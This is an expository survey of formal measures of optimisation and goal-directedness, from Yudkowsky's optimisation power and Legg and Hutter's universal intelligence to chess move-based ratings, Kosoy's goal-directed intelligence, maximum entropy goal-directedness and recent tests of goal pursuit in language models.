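Counting outcomes ignores how much better one outcome is than another. If A, B and C are equally likely by default, reaching B scores 0.6 bits whether B is almost as good as A or barely better than C. Many people would give more credit in the first case.

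*Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a score that takes this into account and doesn't change under a positive affine transformation of the utilities. One candidate measures every utility relative to the worst outcome, then calculates the share of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. With utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0, A contributes 1/1.6, or 62.5%, so reaching A scores −log₂(0.625), or 0.68 bits. But the score depends on the worst outcome even if that outcome can't happen. Adding an outcome with a utility of −1,000 and zero probability raises the score for A to 1.58 bits.

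John Wentworth connects utility to bits differently, by turning a utility function into a probability distribution, for instance by making each outcome's probability proportional to 2 to the power of its utility. Maximising expected utility is then equivalent to minimising the expected length of the outcome's description in a code suited to that distribution. However, each extra unit of expected utility shortens the expected description by exactly one bit, so multiplying the utilities by ten also multiplies the number of bits saved by ten.

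The difficulty seems to be general. It is natural to require the following of a score that compares what the agent achieved with the default:

- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities change the score only slightly.
- Multiplying all utilities by a positive number leaves it the same.
- Adding a constant to all utilities leaves it the same.
- It is zero if the agent's expected utility equals the default.
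- It rises whenever the agent's expected utility rises.
- The score for a mixture of two distributions over outcomes is the same mixture of their scores.

Any score that meets all six requirements is expected utility measured from the default, with only the unit left to choose. For example, we could divide the gain in expected utility by the difference in utility between A and C. If the default gives A, B and C equal chances, an agent that secures B then scores 0.07 and one that secures A scores 0.47. A cleverer unit might still lead to something new, so this doesn't prove that the search is hopeless.

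Scott Garrabrant proposed giving up the last requirement. His score is the smallest change to the default distribution that would have raised expected utility as much as the agent did, measured in bits by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Securing A still scores 1.58 bits. Securing B scores only about 0.02, even though it changes the world a great deal, because slightly raising the odds of A would have increased expected utility as much.

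A score that rises with expected utility measures how well an agent achieves its own goals, not how difficult its actions are. Suppose someone whose goal is money could earn more from a menial job than from a robbery. Such a score ranks the job higher, even if the robbery is much harder to get away with. Whether that ranking is right depends on what the score is for.

### Universal intelligence

Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence includes many domains, but his formula covers one space of outcomes at a time. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) combine performance in all environments into a single number. They illustrate the need for this by comparing the chess champion Garry Kasparov with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

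In their framework, the agent acts at each step and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. They consider every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. This cap removes the need for a discount factor, because each environment determines how much early and late rewards count. Suppose there were no cap, and one agent earned 0.9 at every step while another earned 0.2 for 80 steps as it explored and 1 after that. The first would be ahead by 90 to 36 after 100 steps, but behind by 900 to 936 after 1,000. If we used a discount factor to compare them, our arbitrary choice of its value would determine which agent scored higher.

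The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ))·V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all these environments μ. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward that the agent earns in μ, and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a complexity of 30 bits has a weight of about one in a billion. The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments.

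Legg and Hutter base these weights on Occam's razor, since an agent has to choose between many hypotheses that fit what it has seen. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification. The choice of weights matters because an agent that did well only in very simple artificial environments could outscore one that did well only in the complicated environments where people live. No program can calculate K in general, so any practical test has to approximate the formula.

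The fixed reward is a more serious problem for an observer of an unfamiliar agent. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a player guesses how many heads two coins will show, and wins a dollar if the guess is right. Always guessing one head wins half the time. An agent that wanted to guess wrong would always say none or always say two, and would win only a quarter of the time. This agent plays as well as possible for its own goal but scores half as much as the first.

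Legg and Hutter chose to test agents with rewards because a tester can't explain a task to an animal or to most machines. They acknowledge that this tests two abilities together, solving the task and finding out what the task is. The method also works only if the agent wants the reward, as a hungry rat wants food. Other measures, such as goal-directed intelligence and maximum entropy goal-directedness, let the goal vary, and some score the means that are useful for many goals.

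### Chess ratings from moves

Serious chess players nearly always want to win, so chess is a good place to test whether choices reveal skill. Standard Elo ratings are based on results, which depend partly on luck, such as an opponent's blunder. *Skill Rating by Bayesian Inference* (Di Fatta, Haworth and Regan) estimated skill from the moves themselves, and *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) did this on a much larger scale.

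They had a strong chess program, Rybka 3, evaluate up to 50 possible moves in each position. For each move i, they calculated how much worse it was than the best one, in pawns. They counted differences for less when one side was already well ahead, because human errors grow with the size of the advantage. Calling the adjusted difference δᵢ, they gave each move a value

yᵢ = exp(−(δᵢ/s)ᶜ)

and chose the probabilities so that they added up to 1 and satisfied pᵢ = p₀^(1/yᵢ), where p₀ is the probability of the best move. The parameter s stands for sensitivity, and players with a smaller s are better at noticing small differences. The parameter c stands for consistency, and describes how well the player avoids bad moves.

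Suppose a player has only two moves, one of them worse by an adjusted tenth of a pawn, and c is 0.5. A player with an s of 0.07 picks the better move about 70% of the time, and one with an s of 0.16 picks it about 63% of the time. Both values of s occurred among the players in the study. One such choice is very weak evidence of which player made it, so the method needs many moves. The alternatives also matter. If five moves are equally good, the model gives each about a 20% chance, and picking one of them is no sign of skill.

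Regan and Haworth analysed over 6,000 chess games from three periods between 1976 and 2009. They grouped the games in each period by rating, so that both players in a game had ratings close to the same round number, from 1600 to 2700 in the most recent period. Each group contained at least 5,000 positions. They left out the first eight moves of every game, which players often know by heart, and positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead.

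The fitted parameters changed smoothly with the players' ratings. They also stayed much the same from one period to the next, so a rating of 2500 meant roughly the same quality of play in the 1970s as in the 2000s. Later work with this method calculated how large an error players at each level would make, on average, in a fixed set of world championship positions:

| Elo rating | Average error per move, in adjusted pawns |
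|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.0572 |
| 2600 | 0.0624 |
| 2500 | 0.0689 |
| 2400 | 0.0749 |
| 2300 | 0.0843 |
| 2200 | 0.0883 |

The linear formula 3571 − 15,413 × (average error) reproduces all six ratings to within 30 points. That accuracy is for large groups of players. An estimate for one player from a few games is much less certain, because the average errors of players rated 2200 and 2700 differ by only about 0.03 pawns per move.

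### The observer's own skill

Regan and Haworth's ratings depend on Rybka's evaluations of the moves. They estimate that Rybka plays at about 2650 to 2700 at the depth they used, while world champions since 1972 have had ratings of around 2800. When a champion plays a better move than Rybka's choice, the method counts it as a mistake.

An earlier study by Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko used the program Crafty to compare world champions, and José Raúl Capablanca ranked first. The study faced the same doubt, as one reservation was that Crafty's rating was no more than 2620, according to ChessBase's *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*. Guid and his colleagues later ran analyses with other programs to address this.

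Such judgements stop working when the agent is efficient, in Yudkowsky's sense, relative to the observer. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as instrumentally efficient relative to an observer if, within some domain, its strategy always achieves at least as much of what it wants as the best strategy the observer can think of. The agent is epistemically efficient if the observer can't predict the direction of its errors. Prices in a busy stock market are a rough example of epistemic efficiency. They are often wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably say in advance whether they are too high or too low.

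Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* compares chess programs from 1985 and 2015. A decent amateur could notice that the older program moved its queen more often than winning required. If the newer one makes a move that looks bad, the amateur should conclude that the move is better than it looks. An amateur can't tell from their moves which of two programs like the newer one is stronger, because neither makes a mistake the amateur can recognise.

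The amateur can still tell the two programs apart by having them play each other and counting the wins, even without understanding the moves. When there is no opponent, Yudkowsky suggests comparing an agent's results with the observer's expectations. An observer with worse information than the agent will underestimate how good the agent's plans are. If the observer gives each of a hundred plans a 30% chance of success and 90 of them succeed, the agent almost certainly knows something that the observer doesn't.

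## How compact utilities make goals and intelligence inferable

The measures in the previous section start from a known goal. If the observer may choose the goal afterwards, anything can get a perfect score, whether or not it is an agent. For example, a rock's behaviour is optimal under a utility function that gives 1 to the rock lying exactly where it is and 0 to any other outcome. The economist Robin Hanson raised this objection in 2008, in response to Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power. He argued that without a narrow enough prior over possible preferences, we might explain any behaviour as optimising some preferences. He added that this doesn't seem to be much of a problem in practice.

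Yudkowsky replied with a comparison to message length. Someone sending the shortest possible description of what a system does would mention its preferences only if they helped to predict its behaviour, or at least made some outcomes more surprising than others. In Yudkowsky's view, an observer should believe that a system is optimising exactly when the sender would mention its preferences. The rock's utility function fails this test because nobody could write it down before the rock came to rest, and it doesn't help to predict what the next rock will do.

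This reply relies on compact utilities, which are utility functions with a short description, as opposed to ones that list behaviour case by case.

### Counting the bits

Suppose an agent lives in a maze of 100 squares, and the observer knows where the walls are. The agent has four possible moves and always makes the same move from a given square. Naming a move takes 2 bits, so listing the move for every square takes 200 bits. But if the agent always takes the shortest route to one particular square, the observer can instead describe its moves with the name of that square, which takes 7 bits, and a program that finds shortest routes. If the program takes 50 bits, the whole description takes 57 bits.

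| Squares in the maze | Listing the moves | Target and planner | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 bits | 55 bits | −5 bits |
| 100 | 200 bits | 57 bits | 143 bits |
| 10,000 | 20,000 bits | 64 bits | 19,936 bits |

In the smallest maze, describing the agent's goal takes at least as many bits as it saves. In larger mazes, the list of the agent's choices grows in proportion to the number of squares, while the description of the goal grows by only one bit each time the maze doubles in size.

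If the agent picked its moves at random, describing them through a utility function would almost certainly be no shorter than listing them. There are 2²⁰⁰ possible lists for 100 squares but fewer than 2⁵⁸ descriptions of 57 bits or less, so the chance that a random list has such a short description is below 1 in 10⁴². The observer could still invent a utility function that rewards exactly those moves, but describing it would take about 200 bits, the same as the list.

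An agent that makes mistakes falls in between. Suppose it makes the wrong move in five of the 100 squares. The observer can state the goal and then list the exceptions, which takes about 7 bits for their number and 34 bits to specify them. Including the goal, the total is 98 bits, still less than half of 200. Stating the goal no longer shortens the description once the agent makes the wrong move in more than 31 squares.

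Another participant in the 2008 discussion argued that this works outside mazes because most things that people find it useful to call optimisers keep the same preferences for longer than it takes to observe them repeatedly. A goal inferred today therefore helps to predict tomorrow's behaviour. Things of the same kind, such as two humans, also tend to have similar preferences. A third participant objected that people's sense of what an intelligent being should want comes from their own preferences, and that we would have to justify applying it to aliens or machines.

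### Why short descriptions deserve belief

The preference for short descriptions needs a justification beyond convenience. Alex Altair, in *Draft: Detecting optimization*, gives one by comparing the problem to a coin that lands heads 20 times in a row. A fair coin produces every sequence of 20 tosses with the same probability, about one in a million, yet anyone who saw 20 heads would suspect the coin, because "this coin always lands heads" has a reasonable prior probability. If one coin in 1,000 always landed heads, then after 20 heads that explanation would be about 1,000 times as likely as a fair coin.

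We could also explain a jumbled sequence by inventing a coin that always produces exactly that sequence. But there are about a million such coins, one for each possible sequence, and the prior we give to rigged coins is divided among them. Each coin's low prior cancels out its perfect fit. Similarly, any final state of a system is the best possible state according to some ranking, but most of those rankings are so arbitrary that the observer should give them almost no prior probability.

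Altair also gives a physical reason to expect compact goals. If an optimising system contains a representation of its goal, that representation is part of the world the system is trying to change. It must therefore be much smaller than a full description of the world, and it can't list a separate value for every possible state. This supports the premise that utilities are compact, but it only weakly limits their length, because a human brain could hold a very long description of what its owner wants and still be a tiny part of the world.

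### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

The maze example doesn't fully answer Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about simplicity. Their contrived reward function could run the 57-bit description and reward whatever move it produces, so that goal and its planner together would be nearly as short as the sensible goal and planner.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on agent foundations, compares the lengths instead of adding them. In her definition, a policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there is a utility function U and a prior ζ such that every policy π′ that achieves at least as much expected utility as π satisfies

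C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g

The terms have these meanings:

- C(U) is the complexity of the utility function. It includes the length of the program that computes the function and a charge for the time and memory it needs. The charge for time is logarithmic, so searching through 2ⁿ possibilities costs about as much as storing n bits.
- ζ is what the agent believes about its environment at the start, and D(ζ₀‖ζ) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a default prior ζ₀, which favours simple environments, and these beliefs. If an agent is 99.9% sure of one strange environment and otherwise follows the default, this costs up to about 10 bits. Ruling out everything else completely would make the cost infinite.
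- C(π′) is the complexity of a policy that does at least as well as the agent's own. Since the inequality must hold for all such policies, the simplest one decides the score, and an agent gains nothing by being needlessly complicated.
- g is what remains after subtracting the costs of the goal and the beliefs.

For example, suppose a box opens only for the right 40-bit key, and an agent enters it correctly the first time. A short program can check whether a key is right, but the only way to find the key is to try all the possibilities. A policy can either store the key or search for it, and each takes about 40 bits. If describing the goal of opening the box takes 5 bits and describing how the box checks keys takes 15, the agent scores about 20.

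We could also say that the agent likes entering those 40 digits. This utility function has to specify the digits, so its description is about as long as the policy's, and g is close to zero. The belief that any other sequence leads to disaster also has to specify the digits. A positive score therefore requires a goal that is easier to state than to achieve.

### The wrapper objection

A commenter on Kosoy's proposal objected that any policy can be recast as optimising a reward function by wrapping it in a short instruction to reward whatever it does. The policy is then at most slightly more complex than the reward function, and any trick that shortens one also shortens the other. This seemed to imply that no policy could be much more complex than its utility function.

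Kosoy answered that this holds for the contrived reward function, which is why it earns a score near zero. Other reward functions can be far simpler than the policies that maximise them. A chess grandmaster's policy is much more complex than the rules for deciding who has won a game. The commenter regarded the wrapper as a small overhead, but a high score would require a strongly negative overhead, meaning that the reward function is much simpler than the policy.

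Kosoy first thought that this answer depended on counting time and memory. If only the length of programs matters, the instruction "find the best policy for U and ζ" is a short description of that policy, so the policy is at most slightly longer than the utility function and the prior together. She later noticed that her default prior, which combines all computable environments, is an exception. No program can compute this prior, so no program can carry out the instruction in general. An agent could therefore have an unlimited score even if only length mattered. Kosoy calls such an agent, which could not be a computer program, perfectly goal-directed.

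Her definition also distinguishes a goal from its opposite. Under Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, an observer can say that a grandmaster wants to lose and keeps failing. But if the goal is losing, almost any policy, including very simple ones, does at least as well as the grandmaster's, so g is not positive. Her definition rules out this goal because the observer looks for the goal under which the agent is most competent, which is an assumption that the agent's moves don't prove.

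### Relation to earlier measures

Kosoy notes that, for a fixed utility function and prior, g is essentially Yudkowsky's optimisation power applied to policies instead of outcomes. Each policy gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus its complexity, and the observer finds the share of the total weight held by policies that do at least as well as the agent's. In the box example, that share is roughly 2⁻⁴⁰, so the agent's optimisation power is about 40 bits, 20 of which offset the complexity of the goal and the beliefs.

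Kosoy also compares her measure, g, with universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter's measure of an agent's average performance over all computable environments. Universal intelligence depends heavily on the programming language used to define simplicity. AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans using a prior favouring simple environments, has the highest possible universal intelligence. But in some languages, every action but one leads to permanent punishment in the simplest environments, so AIXI repeats that action forever and still gets the top score. Changing the language changes g by at most a constant, and doesn't affect which policies are perfectly goal-directed when only length counts.

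She expects high scores to be rare among policies picked at random. For any computable way of picking them and any small probability, such as one in a million, there should be a level of g that a random policy has less than that probability of exceeding. If so, a high enough score would be good evidence that something other than chance produced the policy.

### Do intelligent agents have definite goals?

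Kosoy conjectured that intelligent agents have well-defined goals and beliefs. Under her conjecture, if two different pairs of utility function and prior both give the same policy a very high score, the best policy for one pair is nearly optimal by the other's standards. She considered this especially important because it opposes Armstrong's thesis that nobody can deduce preferences from behaviour alone.

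Another commenter pointed out that even if the conjecture is true, two different utility functions can have the same optimal policy, so the observer still can't deduce which one the agent has. Kosoy replied that the aim is to produce behaviour that serves the utility function, not necessarily to infer it. Copying the agent would be enough if it were already optimal. She hoped an observer could do more than copy, by watching an agent that does its best with limited computing power and working out what would be best for it with more.

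In the same reply, Kosoy said she thought her formal statement of the conjecture was false, though a different version might work. Her measure excludes many contrived goals, but it doesn't guarantee that the remaining goals agree. A helper who acts on one of them could still do badly when judged by another.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, ask whether it is worthwhile to explain a system's behavior by positing a goal. They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between predicting a system from its physics and predicting it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. They call a system a device when the best explanation of its behavior is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent when the best explanation is a goal it pursues.

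Newton's laws predict a falling stone's path more easily than the goal "reach the ground", which would still leave us to explain why the path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "heat when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The neural network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo also just reacts to the board, but a mechanical description of it is an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. Using the short description takes more computing time, though, because the observer still has to work out which moves win.

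To compare the explanations, Orseau and colleagues give agents and devices a prior probability of one half each and apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

M_agent is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the goals considered, and M_device is its probability averaged over all the mechanical rules. Averaging replaces an explicit penalty for complexity. If there are very many possible rules, each gets little of the prior, so a system that follows one of them has to behave consistently for a while before the evidence favours that rule.

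The researchers tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle was an agent, its goal was to reach one of the balloons, and it made some share of mistaken moves. If it was a device, it chose each move based only on what was in front of it and its last move, also with some mistakes. This gives 24 situations and about 10¹⁴ possible rules for a device. The researchers chose the triangle's paths themselves.

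| Path of the triangle | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | Device | 300 million to 1 |
| Straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 were enough | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Turning whenever it met a wall | Device | At least 30 million to 1 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | Agent | 700 trillion to 1 |
| 100 random moves | Device | 12 to 1 |

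The clumsy path to a balloon gave stronger evidence of a goal than the direct path because it was much longer and most of its moves still helped, in a part of the grid where the balloon was hard to reach. This fits the maze example, where including a goal shortened the total description of the moves despite a few mistakes, and shortened it more when there were more moves to explain.

The path with two targets favoured an agent over a device only because Orseau and colleagues had the observer consider agents that could change their goal on the way. If the observer had considered only agents with fixed goals, the same path would have favoured a device by about a trillion to one.

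Assigning a probability of one quarter to each of the 100 random moves would have predicted them about 20 times as well as the device explanation did. The device explanation won only because the comparison didn't include chance as a third option. An observer who gets odds of 12 to 1 from such a method should also check whether the winning explanation predicts better than chance.

The wrapper problem reappears when the observer considers all possible programs. A single program can read any goal and carry it out, so the shortest device description is longer than the agent description by at most the length of that program. Penalizing computing time weakens this limit. But if the observer then exempts agents' planning from the penalty, almost everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by counting each bit of a goal's description twice, which shows that the balance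 between the two explanations is partly up to the observer.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues replace the verdict of agent or device with a score. They measure how much better a utility function predicts the agent's behaviour than random guessing does. To predict behaviour from a utility function, they use policies that are as random as possible given how much expected utility they achieve. In a Markov decision process, these are the softmax policies, with every possible reliability β. The maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, of a policy π for a utility function U is

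MEG(π, U) = max over β of E[ln π_β(a) − ln(1/k)]

where π_β(a) is the probability that the softmax policy gives to the agent's actual action a, k is the number of actions available, and E is the average over the agent's behaviour. When the agent makes several decisions, their contributions add up.

In one example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting softmax policy also moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The logarithm of the probability this policy gives to the mouse's actual move averages −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a policy that chooses by coin toss. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. These numbers use natural logarithms, so they are in nats, and 0.69 nats is one bit.

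Because β can take any value, multiplying the utilities by ten or adding a constant doesn't change the score. Choosing β in advance would make the mouse seem more goal-directed whenever the observer wrote the same preferences with larger numbers. The score is also zero for any goal that the agent can't affect.

Unlike Kosoy's measure, MEG doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite. Since β can be negative, a mouse that moves away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19 for wanting it. MacDermott and colleagues think this fits the idea of measuring how unlikely the mouse's behaviour is to be accidental, and note that a minus sign could be added to the scores of agents that do worse than chance.

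### Measuring without a known utility

If the observer doesn't know the utility function, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest MEG over a class of candidates. If the candidates include rewards for the agent's own actions, every policy without random choices gets the maximum score, which brings back the problem of the rock. They avoid this by letting utilities depend only on certain variables, such as where the agent ends up rather than which moves it makes. They mention a penalty for complex utility functions as an alternative.

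This solution makes chatbots harder to study. A language model acts by producing text, so a high score for goals about that same text means little. The observer first has to decide which effects outside the text the model might be pursuing. If the model is pursuing one that the observer left out, its score can be misleadingly low.

They tested both versions on a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right while avoiding a cliff along the top edge. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of pushing it one square towards the cliff. They widened the goal from one square to four and measured the MEG of the best policy each time. For the unknown utility, they trained a small neural network to find the best-fitting utility function over grid positions.

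| Squares in the goal | MEG for the true reward | MEG for an unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying, and the score for the true reward is lower. The score for an unknown utility stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest part of the goal. The utility function that best predicts its path values only those nearest squares, so it is narrower than the true reward.

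For the one-square goal, the network's utility function scored slightly lower than the true reward. A perfect search over a class containing the true reward would have scored at least as high as that reward. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm can get stuck and guarantees only a lower bound.

In another test, the agent moved at random part of the time. With 10% random moves, the MEG was 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for an unknown utility. Under the softmax model, serious mistakes are rarer than harmless ones, but this agent was just as likely to step off the cliff as to make a harmless detour, which probably explains the large gap. With 70% or more random moves, both scores were close to zero.

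If an agent can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, its MEG for tomorrow's state is at least as high as its MEG for next week's. An observer can therefore detect that the agent is pursuing something without watching for a week. But for the same reason, the observer can't tell from the score whether the agent cares about tomorrow for its own sake.

### How finely to describe a goal

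Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such score can be objective. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and whether it wants to eat the cheese now or only to claim it. Each of these goals is a different utility function, but they all predict the same moves in a maze with one piece of cheese.

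When every policy achieves the same utility, the only softmax policy is the random one, and MEG is zero. This makes some cases that seem to confuse the measure less of a problem. If the maze contains no cheese, wandering at random is as good a strategy as any. The same is true of a stone that can't move, and of a mouse that wants to reach a black hole that will swallow it whichever way it goes.

Their objection about other agents is harder to answer. If two mice compete for the cheese and one walks away, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell, and the other mouse has to guess which. The number of strategies to consider then grows exponentially. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that these scores measure how well a model fits a system rather than a property of the system itself.

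A supporter of compact utilities can accept part of this. When several goals predict the same moves, the shortest is the best guess, and the observer can add "before noon" or "only mozzarella" once the extra words improve the predictions. But which goal is shortest depends on the observer's vocabulary.

*Discovering Agents* uses changes in the environment to test for agency instead. A rock might happen to be the perfect size for reducing the flow of water through a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. The test also helps with the mouse, since an observer can offer it bread to learn whether it wants cheese in particular or any food. But according to MacDermott and colleagues, a formal version of the test gives different answers for the same mouse, depending on which variables the observer labels as mechanisms.

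### Tests on language models

A low score for a goal could mean that an agent doesn't care about it or that it isn't able to achieve it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by comparing a model's results with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

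In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure each one as often as it liked, with an error of about 10%. To find out how well it could measure, the researchers separately asked it to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated how tall its towers would have been if it had measured as carefully as it did in that separate task. The model's score is the fraction of the gap between random towers and these simulated towers that its own towers covered. If random towers average 15 cm, simulated ones 17 cm and the model's own 16 cm, it scores 0.5.

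They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all from 2024 and early 2025, on this task and three others. Every model measured each block fewer times when the measurements were part of a larger task. Most models fell short of a full score on at least some tasks, and the models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks. Telling one model to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed well below what it could have achieved.

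Everitt and colleagues point out that training may have taught these models to keep answers short and finish quickly. A model whose goal is to build a tall tower and keep its answer short could be fully goal-directed and still score 0.5, because their test measures only pursuit of the goal in the instructions.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for other goals more directly by having OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b move through grids to a goal square and comparing its moves with the shortest route. It made more mistakes in larger grids and grids with more walls. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than following a habit such as moving right.

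The next test added a key to the grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. Without a door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In another set of grids with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time.

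An observer could explain this by adding "and it likes keys" to the model's goal. Suppose the addition takes 10 bits to describe, and without it the observer would expect the model to take each of the two routes half the time. Predicting the route with the key 67% of the time saves about 0.09 bits per run, so it takes over 100 runs to save the 10 bits that the addition uses. Even then, the observer wouldn't know whether the model values keys or fetches them out of a habit from other games.

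Arghal and colleagues also trained small programs called probes to read the model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of the grid with the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with these maps, so some of its mistakes may have come from a faulty map rather than a different goal. With a similar aim, Rajcic and Søgaard had trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, but could not train probes to identify a network's task from its raw weights. Very different weights can produce the same behaviour, however, so their result doesn't show that reading a network's activity is hopeless.

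### Language and computing costs

The length of a description depends on the language. The planner in the maze took 50 bits, but it might take 500 in a language poorly suited to describing routes. In a maze of 100 squares, the observer would then need 507 bits to describe the goal and planner, compared with 200 for the list of moves, and would have no reason to infer a goal. In a maze of 10,000 squares, describing the goal and planner would still save more than 19,000 bits. With enough varied behaviour, the choice of language therefore stops affecting whether the observer infers a goal at all.

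Observing more behaviour doesn't help the observer choose between two goals that predict the same moves. If the cheese is the only yellow thing in the mouse's world, "reach the cheese" and "reach the yellow thing" fit everything the mouse does equally well. Which goal counts as simpler then depends on whether the description language has a shorter word for cheese or for yellow. Kosoy's guarantee that changing the language changes g by at most a constant doesn't settle the choice, because a small constant is enough to reverse the order of the two goals.

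Computing these measures is also difficult. Kosoy's definition requires a claim about every policy that does as well as the agent's, and she listed the amount of computation needed to evaluate g as an open problem. MEG is easier to compute, but the observer must be able to run different policies in the agent's environment, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that computing it may be intractable in large environments. In practice, observers compare a few goals they thought of in advance, as Orseau and colleagues did with four balloons.

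### Agents with complicated goals

Some agents may have goals that take a great deal of space to describe. Researchers who built on Kosoy's ideas in 2022 proposed a way to weigh a goal's complexity against how well it explains the agent's behaviour. The probability of a utility function U is proportional to

2^(g(π, U)) × 2^(−K(U))

where K(U) is its Kolmogorov complexity and g(π, U) is now a simpler measure of skill, −log₂ of the chance that a random policy does at least as well as the agent's by the standard of U.

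A preference for compact utilities can delay the discovery of a complicated goal without preventing it. Suppose an observer has two explanations of how someone eats. "She wants as many calories as possible" takes 20 bits to describe, and one random policy in 2³⁰ would achieve that goal as well as she does. A longer account that includes taste, custom and company takes 200 bits, and only one random policy in 2¹⁸⁰ would do as well. Subtracting the length of each description from its bits of skill (30 and 180) gives weights of 2¹⁰ and 2⁻²⁰, so the observer should favour calories by about a billion to one, even if the long account is true. If the observer considers ten times as many situations, and the bits of skill grow in proportion, the weights become 2²⁸⁰ and 2¹⁶⁰⁰, and the observer should strongly favour the long account.

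Inferring an agent's complicated goal from its behaviour depends on the agent being good at pursuing that goal. The 2022 proposal assumes that people are fairly competent, so that a lower level of skill explains their irrational behaviour better than a long list of odd exceptions in their utility function. Its proponents admit that this might be wrong. People may pursue the goals they would endorse so badly that a simpler goal they wouldn't endorse explains their behaviour better. If someone smokes every day but wishes she could quit, "she wants to smoke" is a short explanation that predicts nearly everything she does, and seeing her smoke for more days would only make an observer more confident in it.

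## Recognising intelligence when the goal is unknown

The methods in the previous section all need at least one candidate goal, such as a square in a maze or a balloon on a grid. But people seem able to tell that something intelligent has been at work even when they have no candidate goal in mind. In 2008 Yudkowsky illustrated this with a chrome machine found on an alien planet. Dozens of gears turn inside it without jamming, and large currents flow through cables made of a flexible superconductor, a material that carries current without resistance. A visitor with no idea what the machine does would still conclude that somebody built it.

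This is puzzling if intelligence is skill at reaching goals. The visitor can't calculate the builders' optimisation power, for example, without knowing their target. The visitor can't rule out that the builders wanted a heap of dust and failed badly.

### The inference from the machine

Yudkowsky's answer is that the visitor doesn't know the builders' goal but can still expect it to be regular. Goals with short descriptions tend to stay the same from one moment to the next and from one place to another. The rest of the inference follows from this:

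- Builders who want the same thing tomorrow can often use the same method tomorrow, so they need parts that keep their shape. Metal does this well.
- If it is cheaper to generate power in one place and use it in many, the builders have to move it. Gears transmit force and cables transmit current, whatever the power is for.
- Most shapes that turn against each other at random would jam or fly apart, and natural processes rarely produce ones that mesh. So something probably selected these.

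None of these steps depends on what the machine makes. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* compares making diamonds with making paperclips. The products have almost nothing in common, but the best way to bring energy to the factory is probably much the same for both.

Bayes' rule shows how strong the inference can be. Suppose the visitor starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that builders, rather than a natural process, produced a large structure on this planet. Suppose also that a structure would have meshing gears and superconducting cables with a probability of 0.1 if it had builders, and one in ten million if it had none. Then the odds after seeing the machine are

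(1 / 1,000) × (0.1 / 0.0000001) = 1,000

or 1,000 to 1 in favour of builders.

These figures are only illustrative, but they show where ignorance about the goal comes in. The 0.1 is an average over all the goals the builders might have:

P(machine | builders) = Σ P(goal) · P(machine | goal)

For example, one in five plausible goals might require moving power on this scale, and builders with such a goal might use gears and superconductors half the time. The visitor can estimate this average without knowing the builders' goal.

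If the builders' goal changed at random from moment to moment, durable parts wouldn't help them. Such builders would be no more likely than nature to leave meshing gears behind, so the machine would not be evidence of builders. The table shows how the conclusion depends on the first probability when the other figures stay the same.

| Probability of such a machine, given builders | Odds in favour of builders |
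|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 to 1 |
| 0.001 | 10 to 1 |
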